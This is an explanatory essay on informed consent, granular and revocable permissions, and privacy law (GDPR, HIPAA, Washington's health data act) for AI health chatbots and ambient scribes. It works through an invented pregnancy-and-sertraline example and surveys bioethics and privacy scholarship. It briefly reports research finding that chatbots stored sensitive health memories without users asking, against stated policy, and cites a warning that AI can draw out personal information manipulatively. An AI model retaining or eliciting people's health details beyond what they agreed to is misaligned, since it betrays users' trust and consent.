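# Informed consent and granular, revocable data permissions for AI health services

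## What happens to a health conversation once an AI receives it

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely and with a fair understanding of what they are agreeing to. The idea developed in medicine, for treatment and research on human subjects, and data protection law later adopted it for personal information. AI health services make informed consent harder to apply. People type their symptoms, medicines and worries into chatbots, and software processes their conversations with doctors. The companies and clinics that run these tools often ask people once, at sign-up or check-in, to agree to any later use of this information. One proposed alternative is to let people grant separate permissions and withdraw them later.

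A health conversation is any exchange, typed or spoken, in which a person reveals something about their health to a chatbot, or to a clinician while AI listens. In an invented example, a woman writes, "I stopped taking sertraline because I'm pregnant, and my sister has bipolar disorder." She has disclosed a medicine, her decision to stop it, a pregnancy, and the diagnosis of a relative who is not part of the conversation. Because sertraline is commonly used to treat depression and anxiety, one can also infer that she has probably had one or the other, though she mentioned neither. She had good reason to mention her sister, since a family history of bipolar disorder can affect a doctor's choice of antidepressant.

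### How many people do this

About a third of American adults use AI for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year. Sixteen percent had asked it about mental health, and 9% had talked through their own mental health concerns with an AI as they might with a companion.

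OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to its chatbot. Christakis's *The health AI agent rush* cites an earlier company figure of 230 million.

Clinics have adopted AI quickly too. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals on the Epic records system had adopted ambient AI, which drafts medical notes from the sound of a visit. But a hospital's adoption is a poor guide to whether AI is used in a given visit. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI sentiment report*, 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in 2026, up from 21% in 2024.

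### Three places the message could go

The woman might type her message into a general chatbot that she has connected to her medical records. Between January and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched health products that connect to such records, according to Christakis. The chatbot may already have access to her sertraline prescription. Her message adds that she has stopped taking it and that her sister is ill, neither of which is in her records.

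She might instead use a dedicated app for mental health or symptom checking. The app presents the exchange as a form of care, but the firm that runs it may send her text to a larger company's language model to produce the reply. Both firms then handle her message, and she may not know the name of the second.

Or she might say it aloud to her doctor while an ambient AI scribe is running. The scribe turns the conversation into a draft note, which the doctor checks and files in her medical record. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that launched the software everywhere at once. But doctors who have a scribe don't always use it. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* covers more than 1,800 clinicians with the tool, of whom only 32% used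 it in more than half of their visits. A patient therefore cannot tell from one visit whether the scribe will be on at the next.

Different laws govern these settings. For instance, Christakis points out that hospital records fall outside HIPAA, the American health privacy law, once a patient connects them to one of the consumer chatbots.

### Why a conversation is unlike a form

A clinic's intake form has boxes for current medicines, pregnancy and perhaps family history. The patient can see what kind of fact belongs in each box and can leave any of them blank. The woman who sent the sertraline message was explaining her situation without such boxes, and the categories "reproductive health" and "data about a relative" appear only when somebody sorts her words afterwards.

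The patient also has a reason to disclose more than she needs to. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) studied fifteen people who took health questions to ordinary chatbots. Six worried that their first message would leave out something important. Participants tried to remember what clinicians usually asked them and used those questions as a checklist. The sample is too small to show how common the worry is. But a clinic decides what is relevant when it writes a form, while a patient using a chatbot has to guess, and she is more likely to get a good answer if she says more.

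Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. The largest category, about 40% of these disclosures, was age, gender or occupation that the user gave as context for a health question. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to label the conversations, and 94% of the 200 labels they checked by hand were right.

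In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers ChatGPT use in the same four countries, health questions make up only 5% to 12% of conversations. That figure is based on what users asked for, while Zaman and Hoque counted the health information users disclosed, defined broadly enough to include diet and sleep. The different definitions may explain part of the gap. It would also arise if people mentioned health details while asking about something else, such as an allergy when looking for a recipe, and OpenAI has evidence that they do. The company built a separate space for health chats, then found that among people with access to it, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place elsewhere. Any permission scheme that relies on people to separate out their health information in advance will have the same problem.

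Users often mention relatives. Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, with identifying details removed. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, in one in seven of the conversations about symptoms and managing conditions, the user was asking for someone else, typically a child, an ageing parent or a partner. The sertraline message would not count towards that figure, because the woman is asking about herself and mentions her sister in passing.

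KFF found that 77% of adults worry about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who use AI for health had uploaded test results, doctor's notes or similar material, and 65% of those uploaders were also worried. An upload is therefore weak evidence that the person accepts whatever happens to the information next. In the Netherlands, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked 1,388 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about conditions such as anaemia or an eating disorder. Willingness to disclose was more closely related to the benefits and risks people perceived than to the type of condition. This is a correlation based on imagined chats. If it holds in real ones, it matters a great deal whether people understand the risks correctly, and for that they need some idea of where their information goes.

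### From the first message to outside companies

**Collection** is the point at which an organisation obtains the information. The chatbot company obtains the woman's message when she presses send, but it may collect other data too. The 19 November version of OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists connected medical records, lab results, prescriptions and vital signs, along with whatever users type about their own and their family's health history. That last item covers the sister's diagnosis, although the sister has agreed to nothing. Outside intermediaries such as b.well and HealthEx may carry the records from hospital to chatbot. A scribe collects sound, including remarks that never reach the note. Before agreeing, the woman would have to know what the service collects besides her message, and who handles it on the way.

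**Processing** is what people or computers then do with the information. European law uses the word more broadly, to include collection and sharing. The language model generates a reply from her message, the earlier conversation and, if she allows it, her connected records. Some processing happens when she hasn't asked anything. For example, OpenAI may send updates when new records arrive or when its software detects a trend in her data. She would need to know whose model produces the reply, whether that supplier keeps a copy, and what other data the software combines with her words.

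Many chatbots also store **memories**, short notes about the user that the software uses in later conversations. Her message might leave behind a note that she is pregnant and has stopped sertraline, and the note could outlast the pregnancy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. The memories of 35% of participants included health information, although OpenAI's stated policy was to store sensitive details only when a user asked. Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share of unrequested memories, 95%, in a set of 7,051. Both teams looked for requests by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", so they would have missed requests worded unusually, but that could hardly explain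 figures this high. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI has since changed how memory works, and neither team tested the new version.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits, so that a cough somebody has this week becomes a fact about them. They support this with a set of examples, but their own risk scale rated the same share of memories and conversations, 3.6%, as high or extreme risk. The evidence that AI systems form memories without being asked is much stronger than the evidence that those memories are more dangerous than the chats. Either way, the woman would need to know that a memory exists, what it contains, and whether deleting the chat also deletes it.

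**Human review** means that a person reads the exchange. OpenAI says it may review content, and its notice lists customer service and safety monitoring among the jobs it gives to outside vendors. Christakis compared the five record-connecting products and found that four had vague descriptions of the limits on human access or none at all. When a doctor uses an AI scribe, the patient expects the doctor to read the draft, but she is less likely to have thought about whether the software company's staff can play back the recording. Her decision depends on what would lead someone to open her conversation, who employs that person, and whether her name is attached.

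**Training** uses conversations to adjust a model that will later serve other people. OpenAI's training terms changed twice in 2026. In January, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that it did not train its foundation models (the general models behind its products) on conversations in the separate health space. In July it dropped the requirement to use that space and promised not to train on any conversation that drew on connected records, whatever the user's settings. Under the November notice, the synced records themselves stay out of training, but OpenAI may use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If the woman connected her records in August and writes her message in December, the terms she read in August no longer apply.

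Christakis notes that a company can keep a promise not to train on health data and still use the data for product analytics or quality improvement. He also notes that Amazon describes training on "abstracted patterns" that do not directly identify anyone. The woman would need to know what the company counts as training, and whether it can undo that training if she later changes her mind.

**Sharing** passes the information to another person or organisation. OpenAI says it does not sell personal data, but its notice allows disclosure to vendors, to authorities when the law requires it, in connection with a business transaction, and to people or services the user chooses. Some disclosures are hard to foresee. Christakis cites a court order that required OpenAI to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversation logs in a copyright case. A list of recipients would help the woman only if it also showed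 which ones she can refuse, such as another app, and which she cannot, such as a court that orders disclosure.

### Agreeing, agreeing in part, and withdrawing

The primary use of the woman's message is to answer her question, which is why she wrote it. In the clinic, the primary use of what she says is her care, including the note her doctor needs. All other uses, such as research, model training, advertising or sale, are secondary. The line is not always clear. If the AI remembers her message and gives better advice next week, that looks like part of the service, but the same memory might surface months later when she asks for help with a job application. Christakis found that the five products poorly defined the boundary between primary and secondary purposes.

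Binary acceptance is a single yes or no to every use of the data. If the app has only an "I agree" button, the woman cannot get an answer about sertraline without also accepting the memory, review, training and sharing. She can give or refuse a granular permission separately, by type of data, purpose, recipient or period. She might let the service use her message to answer her, refuse training, and allow a memory only until the baby is born. Permission by type of data is harder to apply than permission by purpose, which can cover the whole message. To use her pregnancy and ignore her sister's diagnosis, the software would have to separate details within one sentence.

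Revoking, or withdrawing, a permission can mean that the organisation stops collecting data, stops using it, or must erase what it holds. In practice, one can happen without the others. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the company deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects a source, but anything already in the chat history stays until the user deletes those chats. Disconnecting the source would therefore remove the woman's prescription record but not her message. In the clinic, refusing the scribe at her next appointment would prevent a new recording, but the note from her previous appointment would normally stay in her file.

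## What makes consent valid, and the case against a single yes or no

A tap on "I agree" gives a company a record that somebody accepted its terms, but it doesn't establish that the woman who wrote the sertraline message has given informed consent. Bioethicists have argued since the 1970s about what consent is, mostly with surgery and medical research in mind, and they still disagree.

### Consent as authorization

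The usual analysis lists five elements: disclosure of the relevant facts, comprehension of them, voluntariness, competence to decide, and the act of consenting. In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) regard this list as a useful guide for writing consent rules, but define informed consent instead as an autonomous authorization. A person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. She must also understand that she is authorizing it, so merely going along with a proposal is not enough.

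Beauchamp and Faden contrast this with consent in an institutional sense, meaning approval that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. Either can occur without the other: a minor may understand a treatment and freely authorize it without her consent being valid under the rules, while an adult's signature may be valid even if she did not understand the form. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians said that informed consent had anything to do with a patient's permission or agreement. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient. A company makes the same mistake if it treats publishing a privacy notice as obtaining consent.

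Under the authorization standard, the woman has consented to the reply because she asked for it. Her consent to training is more doubtful. She authorized it if she knew that the company might train a model on her message and that tapping the button permitted this, but not if she thought she was only dismissing a screen to get an answer. The company's records would look the same in both cases.

Beauchamp and Faden require her to understand only material information, which is what a reasonable patient would need in order to choose. Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi (2021) argue similarly in *AI, big data, and the future of consent* that patients can consent to an operation without knowing how the heart works, and that users rarely need a detailed account of how an algorithm learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also describes a more demanding individual standard, which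 requires disclosure of whatever the particular person would find relevant, so no standard form could meet it for every user. If the woman has not yet told her employer about the pregnancy, relevant information might include whether employers can ever obtain the data.

Careful reading would not help her where a policy is vague or silent about who can read her messages, as Christakis found most were. This weakens the company's possible defence that she had the chance to read the terms. Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even for a patient who ignores a simple explanation, but that view assumes somebody offered one.

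### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill defend a different account in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). People have standing obligations to one another, such as not cutting or deceiving each other or betraying a confidence. Consent waives some of these obligations in a controlled and specific way. A patient who consents to surgery lets a particular surgeon cut her for a particular operation, but she doesn't give the surgeon permission to lie to her.

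In a chapter called *How to rethink informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill object to picturing information as something that flows from one person to another, because this leaves out the act of communicating. On their view, a request for consent has to be intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest. Long terms that nobody can follow don't meet this standard, even if they include every fact.

Applying the waiver account to the sertraline message means identifying which obligation each use would breach without the woman's consent. Generating the reply breaches none, since she requested it. Letting a contractor read the message may breach a confidence, and using it to sell her prenatal vitamins exploits that confidence for the company's own ends, so each of these two uses needs its own waiver.

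O'Neill (2001) explains in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* why a waiver for one use doesn't extend to the next. People always consent to a proposal under some description, and that consent does not automatically extend to what the proposal implies or causes. Similarly, somebody can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is, although they are the same object. So the woman can agree to "improving our services" without agreeing that a contractor may read about her pregnancy, even if that is how the company improves its services.

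The two accounts are compatible up to a point. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) combines them, holding that people have a perimeter of rights, which an autonomous authorization relaxes for a specific act. The accounts differ more over how detailed consent must be. If the purpose of consent is to promote autonomy, it is hard to say when a person has enough information and choice. Manson and O'Neill hold that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, accepts O'Neill's criticism of how medical ethicists appeal to autonomy but finds this more modest view of consent an inadequate replacement.

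The waiver account is also harder to apply to chatbots, because it depends on obligations that exist before anyone asks for consent. A doctor owes the woman confidentiality from the start, but it is less clear what a chatbot company owes her before she accepts its terms.

### Which obligations apply to a chatbot

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is one way to fill the gap. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people judge whether sharing information is appropriate by the norms of the setting. Five things matter: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. When the woman tells her doctor that she has stopped sertraline, the doctor may tell a pharmacist, because medical norms allow it. Telling an advertiser the same fact would violate those norms, because the recipient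 and the terms would be wrong. The person's consent is only one of the possible terms, and confidentiality is another.

Kassam, Ilkina and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context*, use the theory to explain trust in digital health services: people trust a service to the extent that it handles information as they expect. The theory also explains why it matters when a patient connects a hospital record to a chatbot. The contents of the record stay the same, but a new recipient receives them under new terms.

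Contextual integrity gives less guidance where norms are unsettled. Someone who treats a chatbot as a doctor will expect confidentiality, while someone who treats it as a search engine may expect the company to keep the query and profit from it. Nissenbaum proposes asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. In health, this test would count against any use of data that made people afraid to describe their symptoms.

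### One yes hides what the person accepted

Suppose that besides answering the woman's message, the app could store it in memory, have people review it, use it for training, and share it. She might accept or reject each use, so there are sixteen possible sets of preferences, but a single button records only two answers. If she wants the reply badly enough, she will tap "I agree" whatever her preferences are.

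Consent permits only the uses that a person actually accepted. Someone who says yes to a bundle of four uses might accept all of them or dislike all of them, so the company cannot infer from her yes alone that she accepted the use of her data for training.

People often accept bundles without any problem. A surgical patient doesn't sign separately for the incision and the stitches, because the stitches are part of the operation. But the chatbot can answer a question about sertraline without training on it. The argument against a single yes or no therefore applies to uses that the company could separate from the service, which may exclude some forms of memory.

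Manson (2019) raises a stronger objection in *The biobank consent debate*, denying that biobanks, which store blood, tissue and data for research, owe donors a menu of choices. Suppose you ask to borrow my camera for a long trip and warn me that you'll be out of reach. I might prefer that you ask before using it in the rain, but you don't wrong me by proposing terms I can refuse. You would wrong me only if you accepted my conditions and then broke them. Manson argues that a biobank likewise doesn't wrong a donor by making a truthful offer without coercion.

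This is a good argument about biobanks, where a donor who refuses usually loses nothing, but the woman would lose the answer to a question about her pregnancy. The camera case also assumes that the owner understands the terms, and a bundle makes that less likely. Granular permissions address the bundling argument by letting her refuse training and still get her reply, which makes her yes to training much better evidence that she accepts it.

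### Uses change after the agreement

A person can consent only to what has been described to her, and companies later find uses for her data that they did not describe. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research and doesn't foresee that the data might help train algorithms for unrelated conditions or commercial products. Andreotta and colleagues call this the problem of repurposed data. The terms themselves can also change quickly, as OpenAI's training terms did during 2026.

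Health conversations add another timing problem, because at sign-up the woman agrees to the use of messages she has not yet written. The chatbot's follow-up questions may then lead her to reveal things she had not planned to mention. IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the ethics of automating consent* (2018) warned that AI systems in social settings can draw personal information out of people in unexpected and even manipulative ways.

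A longer list of choices at sign-up does not solve either problem, because the choices are still fixed on that day. The company would have to ask again when a use changes, let permissions expire, or let people withdraw them. Withdrawal, however, protects people much better against future uses of their data than against past ones. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that a person can agree in a moment, but once a company has trained a model on her data, removing the data's influence is difficult and perhaps impossible at scale.

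### Nobody can foresee every inference

Pistilli and Trevelin retell a story about the American retailer Target. Its algorithm identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls, and a father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after she received advertisements for baby goods. She had not told the shop she was pregnant, and few people would guess that buying cotton balls could reveal a pregnancy. Schneble, Elger and Shaw add in *All Our Data Will Be Health Data One Day* (2020) that old data will become more relevant to health as methods improve.

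The argument also relies on O'Neill's point that consenting to something does not mean consenting to what it implies. The woman agreed to let the company process the sentence she wrote. Software might use that sentence, its date and her later messages to estimate when her baby is due and how likely she is to become depressed again. She did not agree to those estimates, and she could not have listed them in advance.

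Permissions by type of data do little to stop a company from inferring sensitive information. If a user allows the use of information about her medicines but not her mental health, the name of a medicine still hints at her condition. Permissions by purpose do better, since refusing advertising can cover what the company infers as well as what she wrote.

Other people's choices also limit how much her own can protect her. If enough people share their data, an analyst can learn which visible traits go with a hidden one, and then infer the hidden trait in people who refused to share. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority. A company that trained a model on the chats of a few thousand willing pregnant users might learn to recognise pregnancy in the rest, and no setting in the woman's own account could prevent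 that.

### Relatives never agreed

On the waiver account, a person can waive only the obligations that others owe to her. The woman may therefore give up some of her own privacy, but she has no authority to give up her sister's privacy about the diagnosis.

O'Neill discusses the same difficulty with genetic tests. A young person who tests positive for Huntington's disease may learn that a parent, who has no symptoms and never took the test, will develop it. O'Neill rejects requiring the relatives' consent as well, because it would obstruct people who need information about their own health. If the sister had a veto, the woman could not give an accurate family history, which doctors routinely take without contacting the relatives.

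So the argument shows that the woman's consent cannot justify every use of the diagnosis beyond answering her question, but it doesn't show that the chatbot needs the sister's permission to answer it. Giving the woman more detailed choices doesn't change this, because none of them records her sister's decision. A rule that the company may use facts about relatives only to help the person who asked would protect the sister without giving her a veto.

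### People may not be free to refuse

O'Neill observes that patients often have to decide at a time of weakness and distress, among people who know more than they do and whom they don't want to offend. Chatbots remove some of that social pressure but not the distress. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, note that people turn to language models for support with needs ranging from working through emotions to acute distress. Others have nowhere else to ask, and Andreotta and colleagues list the lack of meaningful alternatives among the main obstacles to consent. Curtin University reports that half the Australians in a 2023 survey felt they had to accept whatever terms a service offered, though the question was about data collection in general, not health.

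A lack of alternatives does not necessarily make consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with nasty side effects. She has no decent alternative, but it would be absurd to forbid her doctor to give her the drug. One response is that an offer undermines voluntariness only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away, which a robber's offer does but the doctor's does not.

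By this test, a new chatbot might pass, because it gives the woman an option she did not have before. A clinic that requires an AI scribe at every doctor's visit would fail, because it takes away the unrecorded visits patients used to have. The encyclopedia also describes how researchers can make a choice freer by giving poor patients a life-saving drug whether or not they join a study, and then inviting them to join. Similarly, a chatbot could answer the woman's question whatever she decides about training. Granular permissions can allow this, provided that she loses nothing by refusing.

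Granular choices don't remove the pressure to agree. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, analyse an invented case in which a patient, XY, refuses the AI scribe on a form that offers it as a separate choice and promises that refusal won't affect care. At the clinic, an assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor says, "I rely on this technology," and asks what the concern is. XY gives in, but while being recorded doesn't mention using cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain some new symptoms. The form was granular and XY had already answered it, but the staff reopened the question in a way that made XY justify the refusal.

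### More choices can mean more work

Daniel Solove, a privacy lawyer, argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that the law relies too heavily on "privacy self-management", which gives people notices, access rights and choices and leaves them to protect themselves. Solove doubts that they can. Even careful people deal with too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when they disclosed them. Granular permissions are a form of self-management, so they have the same problem and might make it worse.

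Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a related transparency paradox, in which a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter and one that includes them is too long to read. Andreotta and colleagues similarly argue that adding tick boxes may produce more express consent, meaning explicit agreement to each item, without making that consent any better informed. People also become less likely to read agreements as they receive more of them. Andreotta and colleagues would rather have ethics committees review some commercial uses of personal data, as Australian committees already do for research on human participants, and they suggest replacing dense terms with pictorial contracts.

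If the woman could have switched off human review and didn't, the company can also blame her by saying that she chose to allow it. Gerke and Simon similarly argue that clinics should let patients see and correct AI notes without making patients feel responsible for catching the errors.

The burden of granular consent depends heavily on what happens when a person does nothing. If every secondary use is off by default, a person who ignores the settings keeps her privacy, and she spends time only on the uses she wants to allow. If every use is on, she has to find and understand each one. *Consent as a compositional act* (2024) points out that the layout of an interactive consent page can also nudge people towards particular choices, and that not everybody wants the same amount of detail. With off-by-default settings, researchers would lose the data of people who would have agreed but never got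 round to saying so.

### The defence of broad consent

Broad consent, as its defenders describe it, is more careful than binary acceptance, although the person says yes only once in both. Kristin Steinsbekk, Bjørn Kåre Myskja and Berge Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, compared it with online systems through which donors keep making choices. They concluded that broad consent was the more sustainable arrangement when combined with competent ethics review and an active effort to keep donors informed. On this view, a donor who leaves the assessment of individual studies to a committee is still taking the decision seriously.

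Manson defends broad consent against the charge that it must be uninformed because nobody yet knows what the future studies will be. People can consent to a class of actions, and they are informed if they know what kinds of uses and users that class includes. Manson adds that researchers must make sure donors can assess a proposal that would otherwise breach their rights, but have no general duty to promote donors' autonomy. Manson also argues that offering finer choices takes money that could pay for research, but admits having no reliable costings. If 30,000 donors had asked to be contacted about each new use, every use of a sample would depend on its donor taking the trouble to respond.

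Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who favour letting people choose in advance how researchers should ask for their consent, reply in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*. They argue that methods, purposes, types of data and oversight arrangements all change, so a broad consent gradually stops describing what researchers are doing. They also deny that their preferred national consent platform would have the costs Manson fears. *The case against meta-consent* (Manson, 2020) argues that such a system is permissible but burdensome, and that nobody owes it to donors. The expiry objection seems right about consent that lasts for decades, but it supports asking again after a major change more clearly than it supports offering a detailed menu of choices at the start.

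None of this justifies the typical "I agree" button. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* (2019) accepts broad consent on two conditions: an ethics committee or another competent body must approve each new study, and participants must be able to withdraw at any time. Without that approval, the woman would be trusting the company to review its own studies. If both conditions are met, asking her for a single yes to a described class of health research could respect her well enough, and she might prefer it to repeated requests.

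O'Neill similarly suggests that the public would approve the systems that collect and use data, and individuals would give a more limited consent within them. People would also need a simple way to check that an organisation does what they agreed to and nothing else. For some uses, individual consent might be dropped altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent may be a poor protection in studies of anonymized health records, where the main danger is a security breach, a risk few patients could assess. Legal and technical safeguards would protect patients better, along with democratic decisions about the remaining risk. This reasoning applies to chat logs only if anonymization works on them, and free text about a pregnancy, a medicine and a sister is harder to anonymize than a table of blood results.

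### The case for fixed limits

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy lawyers, would rely on consent much less. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) they argue that it works best when requests are rare, the possible harms are easy to imagine, and people have reason to take each decision seriously. Granular permissions could make the harms easier to imagine, since "show my message to a contractor" is easier to picture than "improve our services", but they also make requests more frequent.

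Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) proposes that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people who trust them with data. Under this duty, a company could not use the data against those people's interests, even if they had accepted terms that allowed it. Medical ethics also limits what consent can permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to waive some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. Spector-Bagdady and London's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025) similarly separates respect for patients' autonomy from whether medical AI benefits them and treats them justly.

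Fixed limits are most useful when individual consent offers little protection. A ban on using health conversations to set insurance prices would protect the sister, who never agreed, and people whose conditions a company inferred from other users' data. It would also protect somebody too distressed to read the settings, all without taking any of their time.

The main objection is paternalism. In what Solove calls the consent dilemma, consent often fails to protect people, but rules that override it take away choices some of them want to make. Loyalty is also harder to define than a ban. If a company trains a model on the woman's message and the model later helps other pregnant patients, the company has used her data for others' benefit, but it is not clear that it has acted against her interests. A regulator or court would have to decide, and she might disagree.

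Defenders of limits can reply that a narrow ban leaves most choices intact. If the law forbade advertising based on health conversations, the woman could still donate her message to research, let the chatbot remember her pregnancy, or use a free service that showed everybody the same advertisements. She could no longer trade her health information for targeted advertisements. Some people may value that option, but its loss is small compared with the protection everybody else would gain.

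## What the law requires, and cases in which consent failed

Laws differ widely in how much they rely on consent. If the woman who wrote the sertraline message lives in Germany, a chatbot company probably needs her explicit consent before using what she wrote about her health. If she says the same words to a doctor in Ohio, the clinic can use them for her care, its billing and much of its administration without her permission.

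### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, including to foreign companies that offer services to people there. It gives organisations six grounds for using personal data, including consent. Article 9 also bans the use of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A doctor can rely on the exception for medical care, which requires a duty of professional secrecy. A company that runs a consumer chatbot usually has no such duty, so it will normally need the user's explicit consent to one or more specified purposes.

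The message would probably be health data even if the woman had mentioned only the sertraline. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, Lindenapotheke, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though a customer might be buying them for someone else.

Under Articles 4 and 7, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company must keep the request separate from other matters and be able to prove that she agreed. Recital 43, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the regulation, presumes that consent isn't free if people cannot agree separately to different kinds of processing where that would be appropriate. So the company would ask separately whether it may use her health details to answer her, for training, and for advertising. A single "I agree" to all three would probably be invalid. Recital 33 allows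 some broader consent, letting people agree to an area of scientific research when nobody can yet specify the exact purpose.

She can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, so a company that let her agree with one tap can't make her write to its lawyers to withdraw. Her withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, but it lets her demand erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, unless the company has another legal reason to keep the data, such as defending a legal claim. She can also stop further training based on her consent, but if a model has already learned from the message, it is unsettled how much of that training she can make the company undo. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each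 case.

Her sister has rights over the diagnosis too. The woman may mention it because the regulation exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption doesn't cover the company. The company doesn't have the sister's consent, and none of the other exceptions in Article 9 clearly fits a consumer chatbot. On a strict reading, the company could not use the diagnosis even to answer the woman.

### HIPAA, and whether it covers a chatbot

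The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers particular organisations, not all health information. Its privacy rule binds health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and healthcare providers that bill electronically, along with contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually none of these. The law firm Epstein Becker Green examined ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare when they launched in January 2026. It concluded that HIPAA does not typically apply to such consumer products, and that the companies' privacy protections were voluntary and contractual.

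Other laws may still apply. Epstein Becker Green lists state privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The same language model can come under HIPAA if a hospital supplies it, and OpenAI sells healthcare organisations a separate product with options for HIPAA compliance. When the woman types her message into ChatGPT at home, HIPAA doesn't require her permission, so she has none to withdraw under that law. Even if her hospital's own chatbot looks almost the same on screen, HIPAA probably applies when she uses it.

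Where HIPAA applies, a clinic may use and disclose a patient's information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without her authorization. Operations include quality assessment, staff training and general management. HIPAA therefore allows a doctor to record a visit with an AI scribe and file the note without asking the patient, although state law may require permission to record.

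The scribe company is the clinic's contractor, and it may use the recording only as HIPAA's privacy rule and its contract allow. But the contract can let it produce de-identified data, which HIPAA no longer protects. To de-identify the recording, the company must either remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying the patient is very small. It could then train a model, without the patient's authorization, on what she told her doctor.

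The clinic needs a signed authorization for most marketing, for selling identifiable records, and for much research unless a review board waives the requirement. The form must describe the information, state the purpose, specify who may disclose the information and who may receive it, and give an expiry date or event. The clinic generally can't make treatment depend on the patient's signature. This authorization is granular and much stricter than the consent on a typical sign-up screen.

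Revoking a HIPAA authorization has limited effect. A patient can revoke it in writing at any time, except to the extent that the clinic has already relied on it. If the clinic has sent her notes to a drug company, it must stop sending more after she revokes, but HIPAA doesn't require it to get them back and may not cover the drug company at all. HIPAA also gives her no general right to have her record erased. She can ask the clinic to restrict how it uses her information for treatment, payment or operations, but the clinic may refuse. The main exception is that she can usually stop the clinic from telling her insurer about a service she has paid for in full herself.

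### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The Washington State Legislature passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 because HIPAA did not protect health data held by many apps and websites. The act's main consent provision, *RCW 19.373.030 Collection or sharing of consumer health data* (2023), allows a company to collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Sharing requires a second consent, "separate and distinct" from the first, unless it is necessary to provide what the person requested.

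Under this rule, the chatbot company could answer the woman's question without a consent screen, because she requested the answer. It would need her consent to train on the message, because it can answer her without training on it. An optional memory feature would probably need consent too. The rule also covers conclusions the company draws about her health. According to the trade group CCIA's (2023) summary of the act, "collect" includes inferring and deriving health data, so an estimate of her risk of depression would count.

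Before a user agrees, the company must clearly disclose the categories of data, the purpose, the specific ways it will use the data, the categories of recipients, and how to withdraw consent. Under the act, accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

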